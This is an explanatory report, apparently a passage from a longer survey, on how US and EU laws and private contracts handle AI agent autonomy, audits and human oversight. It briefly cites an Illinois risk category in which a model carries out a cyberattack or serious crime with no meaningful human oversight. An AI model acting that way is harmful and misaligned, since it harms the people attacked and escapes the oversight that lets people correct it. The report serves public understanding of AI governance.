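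The Illinois Act treats autonomy only as a yes-or-no matter, with no scale of supervision. One kind of catastrophic risk in the Act involves a model that carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a serious crime for a human, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

California will regulate the auditors themselves. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), enacted in September 2026, requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of AI controls required by state law without registering. Auditors may not review their own work, and must report what they did not assess and where they lacked access. The reporting duty could help against the kind of error Knight Capital made when it confirmed its existing controls without considering which failures they would miss. The phrase "level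 of autonomy" appears only in the law's definition of AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and no duty depends on that level.

A second Californian law, SB 813, comes closer to certification. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, it takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary framework in which independent organisations assess AI systems and models. Working groups are to identify standards, which could still include autonomy levels. At the federal level, Tam's *United States* describes voluntary safeguards and several bills that Congress has not passed, some with mandatory audits and shutdown mechanisms.

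Dziennik.pl's *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?* reports that, according to the EU AI Act's official help desk, agents are not a separate legal category. The newspaper adds that autonomy and the use of tools do not automatically make a system high-risk, although both matter when providers assess the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it is used for. Poultney (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, reports that four national regulators took a similar position in November, saying organisations that deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for them under existing rules.

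A US proposal aimed specifically at agents also avoids autonomy levels. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, analysed in Goodman (2026), *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, would let consumers choose an agent to deal with large online platforms for them. The agent would need the user's express authorisation and would have to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The bill is only a discussion draft, and it aims to promote competition and protect consumers, but a harness can provide each of those properties and an outsider can check them.

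Levels are used more in private contracts. Mayer Brown advises that companies buying agents secure the right to human oversight that matches the agent's autonomy level and risk. The parties to a contract can define the level themselves, for one agent and one set of tasks, and renegotiate it when either changes.
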